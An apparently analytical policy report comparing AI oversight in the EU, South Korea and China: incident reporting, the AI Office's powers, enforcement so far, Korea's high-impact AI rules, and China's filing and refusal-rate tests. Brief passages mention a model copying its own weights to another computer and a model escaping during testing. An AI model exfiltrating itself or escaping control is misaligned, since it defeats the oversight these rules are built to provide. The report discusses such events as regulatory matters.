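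Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. It advertises for outside evaluators for four weeks, but the only two organisations with enough expertise are busy. The developer can go ahead with only its internal tests. But if those tests put the model just below the developer's danger threshold, the developer should probably add safeguards or wait, because outside evaluators might have put the model above the threshold.

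The company decides whether an evaluator is qualified and whether its new model resembles an old one, and both decisions are open to abuse. But if it doesn't use outside evaluators, it has to explain why in a report to the Commission's AI Office, normally submitted by the time the model goes on sale. The office can challenge the explanation, though the company doesn't need its approval to release the model.

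The Code also requires signatories to assess their safety framework at least every 12 months. They must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access to these models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to deal with systemic risks, so outsiders may see little of the evidence.

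The Code allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes a model copying its own weights to another computer. California would usually count such a loss of control as an incident only if somebody was hurt.

### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from developers. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through its programming interface, its source code or other means.

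These experts would be more independent than the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, because the developer would not choose them or set their terms of access. The American testing center has no similar power.

The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission's *Article 101* applies this limit both to withholding information and to breaking the main rules. A developer with €50 billion in turnover could therefore owe €1.5 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation.

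The 2026 amendments widened the office's role to include many AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office can inspect the premises of companies that make these systems, copy their records and impose daily penalties if they refuse to cooperate. It must publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and any fine.

The AI Office is independent of developers but answers to politicians at the European Commission, which also runs programmes to expand Europe's AI industry and negotiates with Washington over trade. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States could have a reason to treat an American company leniently.

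The office may also be too small for its job. Christoph notes that the unit for systemic-risk models is small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

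### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of earlier voluntary talks or had not published required summaries of their training data.

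On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

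Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Its duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, and a model still being tested may not be on sale yet. However, the duty to assess risks expressly covers development. The AI Office has the better argument for applying the Act if the model was later sold in Europe, but a model the company only used internally would be a harder case.

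There is no public sign of a fine, a recall or a compulsory evaluation so far, and cases could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. This would stop a company from escaping a fine through delay, but a fine imposed in 2034 for an incident in 2026 would do little for safety in the meantime.

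### Costs, standards and self-assessment

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission has estimated that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system for certain high-risk systems. If the company in Lyon sold its hiring tool to 200 customers, this would be roughly €120 to €200 per customer. A start-up with two customers would find the cost much harder to cover. Simplified paperwork and lower maximum fines help smaller companies, but they still have to run the tests.

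The lack of standards has been a bigger problem. A maker that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal, is legally presumed to comply. Without one, the maker must work out for itself what the Act's general requirements mean for its product. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice does not create the same presumption.

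Missing standards also increase demand for notified bodies, because makers of biometric systems cannot assess their own systems without those standards. To ease the shortage of notified bodies, the amendments let bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them. Those bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act. Makers of most listed systems do not need a notified body, which limits the effect of the shortage.

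The postponement has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the European consumer organisation BEUC complained that the deal weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed chance to simplify further.

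A delay was reasonable, because companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance with requirements nobody had yet spelled out. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection, partly because the Commission was late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These were due in February 2026, and according to Arendt's *AI Act*, the Commission was still consulting on drafts in July.

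The most serious objection to the Act is that makers assess most listed systems themselves. A company that has spent two years on a hiring tool has a strong incentive to find that it complies. The Act does require the company to set its thresholds in advance, keep the evidence and sign a declaration, and the company risks a fine if the declaration is false. This improves on a voluntary framework because an investigator would have something specific to check. But it works only if somebody investigates, and a rejected applicant will rarely know that the software made a mistake.

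The Act lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies for more of the listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available. Random checks would be a cheaper first step. If national authorities examined even 5% of registered systems each year, every maker would have to take the possibility of a check seriously.

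### What American developers disclose because of the Act

Developers must publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model they sell in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. OpenAI and Google have to do this for new models. No US federal policy requires it, though California has a similar disclosure law. The summary mainly helps authors and publishers find out whether a developer has used their work, and reveals little about whether a model is dangerous.

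The reports on systemic risk would be more useful for judging danger, because they include the findings of any outside evaluators. But developers send them to the AI Office in confidence. Americans may therefore benefit from the tests a company ran for European regulators, but not see the results.

### Reviews of the Act itself

The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028 it must report on how well supervision works and evaluate the AI Office. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must review the whole Act.

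The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules but did not move these dates. When the 2028 report is due, the rules for hiring tools and other listed uses will have applied for eight months, and those for regulated products will start applying that day. The Commission will have had two years to observe general-purpose models by then, but will have little evidence about whether self-assessment works.

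## Mandatory rules in South Korea and China

South Korea and China both require companies to assess the risks of some AI systems, but their rules have little else in common. A company in South Korea judges its own system and can then sell it, while a company in China cannot open most chatbots to the public until the country's internet regulator has accepted its test results.

### High-impact AI in South Korea

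South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, making it the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026). The Act covers businesses that develop AI and businesses that build it into products or services for others. A shop that adds another company's model to its customer service chatbot therefore has duties under the Act. Using AI to summarise internal documents does not by itself give a company these duties, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains in the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026).

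The main category is high-impact AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The Act lists the relevant areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis for criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree.

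An AI system in a listed area is not automatically high-impact. Another lawyer, Lee Keun-woo, describes the science ministry's two-step test in a column carried by 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. The company first checks whether its AI works in a listed area, then considers how serious and frequent the harm could be, what would happen if the AI malfunctioned, and how much a person really takes part in the decision. A tool that corrects typing errors in CVs would probably not count as high-impact, but one that ranks the applicants probably would. A manager's signed approval is unlikely to change that if staff simply copy the ranking.

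The company must do this review before it offers the product, and should keep a written record even if it concludes that the AI is not high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the ministry to confirm the classification, but the ministry tells companies to reach their own view first. The ministry's answer can take a long time, so a company has to plan its launch with the wait in mind. A free support desk gives advice but does not decide cases.

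A business with high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, protect users, and have people supervise the system. It must also give a meaningful explanation of the AI's results and a summary of its training data, and document what it has done, according to Cooley (2026). But the Act only requires it to "make efforts" to assess the AI's effects on people's basic rights and to obtain outside certification, so a company can comply without hiring an independent evaluator.

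### The compute threshold, fines and the grace period

Separate safety duties apply to AI trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just cross the Korean threshold, assuming training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called these duties a world first. That claim is hard to accept, because the EU's duties for the most powerful models had already applied for five months and California's for three weeks.

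The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. It can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation, so an order would matter far more to a large developer than the fine. The ministry can fine a company that ignores a corrective order or fails to tell users that they are dealing with AI. If a company only lacks a risk management plan, the ministry must issue an order before it can impose a fine.

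For now, even this system is mostly on hold. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), but it announced a grace period of at least a year. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the grace period covers fact-finding investigations as well as fines. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

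### South Korea's first year

By late September, companies had sent the support desk 461 online requests for advice on the Act, 212 of them (46%) about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. The criteria for high-impact AI also caused confusion. 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026) reported that the ministry was revising its guideline that month to make the criteria more specific.

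The confusion continued into November, when Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said it was still unclear which businesses had which duties. Kang also said the law lacked adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident (김, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026). A business federation had asked for 19 changes in October. One of its complaints was that AI for use only inside a company faced the same rules as AI for customers (박, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, 2026).

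Members of parliament also want changes, but they disagree about the direction. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact, and a third would drop the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction. The amendments that took effect on 21 July mainly encourage public bodies to adopt AI.

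The grace period on fines could end in January 2027. On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it, arguing that fines would cause confusion before the detailed criteria were settled (김, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, 2026). Small companies and start-ups also said they were not ready.

The employers have a reasonable case against fines, but a weaker one against investigations. If the ministry examined 50 hiring and lending tools without fining anyone, it would learn where companies misread the criteria and could publish clarifications. There are no public figures on how many companies have classified a system as high-impact, how many have asked the ministry to confirm a classification, or what developers above the compute threshold have reported. Nobody has published evidence that the Act has made AI products safer,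 and one year without investigations was unlikely to produce any.

### Registration before launch in China

China has no single AI law. Its main rule for chatbots and image generators is a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing if their service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning it could influence what the public thinks or does. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public, but it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

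The provider applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), the internet regulator. The provider submits its safety assessment, list of blocked keywords and test questions, and officials can question the model themselves through a test account. The national office then completes the filing, which for a new public chatbot works much like a licence. An app that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler local registration.

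By the end of 2025 the regulator had accepted filings for 748 services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator, 国家网信办, announced in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that the total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 apps registered locally. Each app must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, so users can check that it has been through the process.

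### The test standard

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the safety assessment and adds detail to a technical document from 2024. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but the government wrote it to support filing, so a provider that ignored it would have trouble getting approval.

The English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups. The provider must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

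| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 8 × 50 = 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 9 × 50 = 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 7 × 20 = 140 |
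| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical answers | 2 × 20 = 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The provider can spread the other 870 questions over the risks as it likes. It must update the bank at least once a month.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. It draws 1,000 questions at random from its question bank, and its staff read the chatbot's answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The staff find problems in 70, so the model scores 93% and passes this check. The company also needs at least 90% on a sample of 1,000 answers that it checks automatically, for example with a classifier.

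The company next tests whether the model refuses the right questions. It needs one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and it tests the model on at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, which for samples of 300 means at least 285 and no more than 15. The company's model correctly refuses 288 but also refuses 18 that it should answer, so it fails the second test. After the developers loosen its filter, it refuses 286 of the first sample and 12 of the second, and passes both tests.

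The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every political topic. It has to train the model to give answers the state will accept.

The rules also restrict training data. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not use that source. Staff must then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be clean.

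### What a pass can hide

The 90% pass rate is averaged over all the risks, so a model can pass despite doing very badly on some of them. Suppose the bank has 50 questions each on gender, age and health discrimination. A sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of each. If the model gave discriminatory answers to all 75 and acceptable answers to the rest, it would score 92.5%. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this.

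The company also draws its own sample, so it could draw several and report the best. A model that gives clean answers to 1,780 of the 2,000 questions, or 89%, should fail. But a random sample of 1,000 has about a 9% chance of reaching the 90% needed to pass, and the best of five samples has about a 37% chance. The regulator's own questions are a useful check on this kind of cheating.

The list of risks leaves out much of what American and European policymakers worry about in frontier models. It has no separate category for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks or for a model escaping human control. Some questions about terrorism or national security might touch on these dangers, but a provider could meet its quota of questions without testing whether the model can break into a network.

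### Changes in 2026

Newer Chinese rules cover more than content. In April 2026 the government adopted rules for AI companions and other services that imitate human interaction, partly because of concern about emotional dependence. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Tying the repeat review to user numbers is sensible because the same fault harms more people as a service grows. The regulator reported the filing of one such service in September and October.

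For generative AI in general, the test standard requires providers to repeat their internal assessment after an important update, but gives them some discretion over which updates are important. In July the regulator also published a draft revision of China's main internet regulation, which dates from 2000. The draft would require security assessments of any online service that can influence public opinion, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). It also adds a section on AI services.

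### Independence and evidence

In both countries the company does most of the assessment. The Chinese system is more independent of the developer, because officials can test the model themselves and keep the service offline if they are not satisfied. However, the organisations that drafted the testing standard include the developers DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. South Korea's ministry can confirm a classification and will eventually be able to investigate, but it does not normally see a high-impact product before it reaches customers.

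Neither system is independent of the state. China's regulator is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and the first group of risks on its list includes harming the national image, so a model's accurate answer about a political scandal could count as a safety failure. South Korea's problem is closer to the US Commerce Department's, because the ministry that enforces the Act also promotes the AI industry. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in September that the country needed responsible development rather than a slower pace. But South Korean companies can challenge an order in court, and lawyers and business groups criticise the Act openly.

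There is more evidence that Chinese companies go through the process than that the process works. The regulator's notices include the number of accepted filings but not test scores, the number of refusals or an estimate of how many services operate without filing. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a compliance rate or tell whether weak models fail. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published the translation of the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they update their models.

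The rules seem to affect political content. A developer that had to pass this test would aim for the kind of censorship the US testing center found in Kimi K2 Thinking. There is no comparable public evidence on whether the standard has reduced discrimination, privacy violations or dangerous medical advice. The regulator could provide some by publishing average scores for each of the five groups, which would not reveal any test questions.
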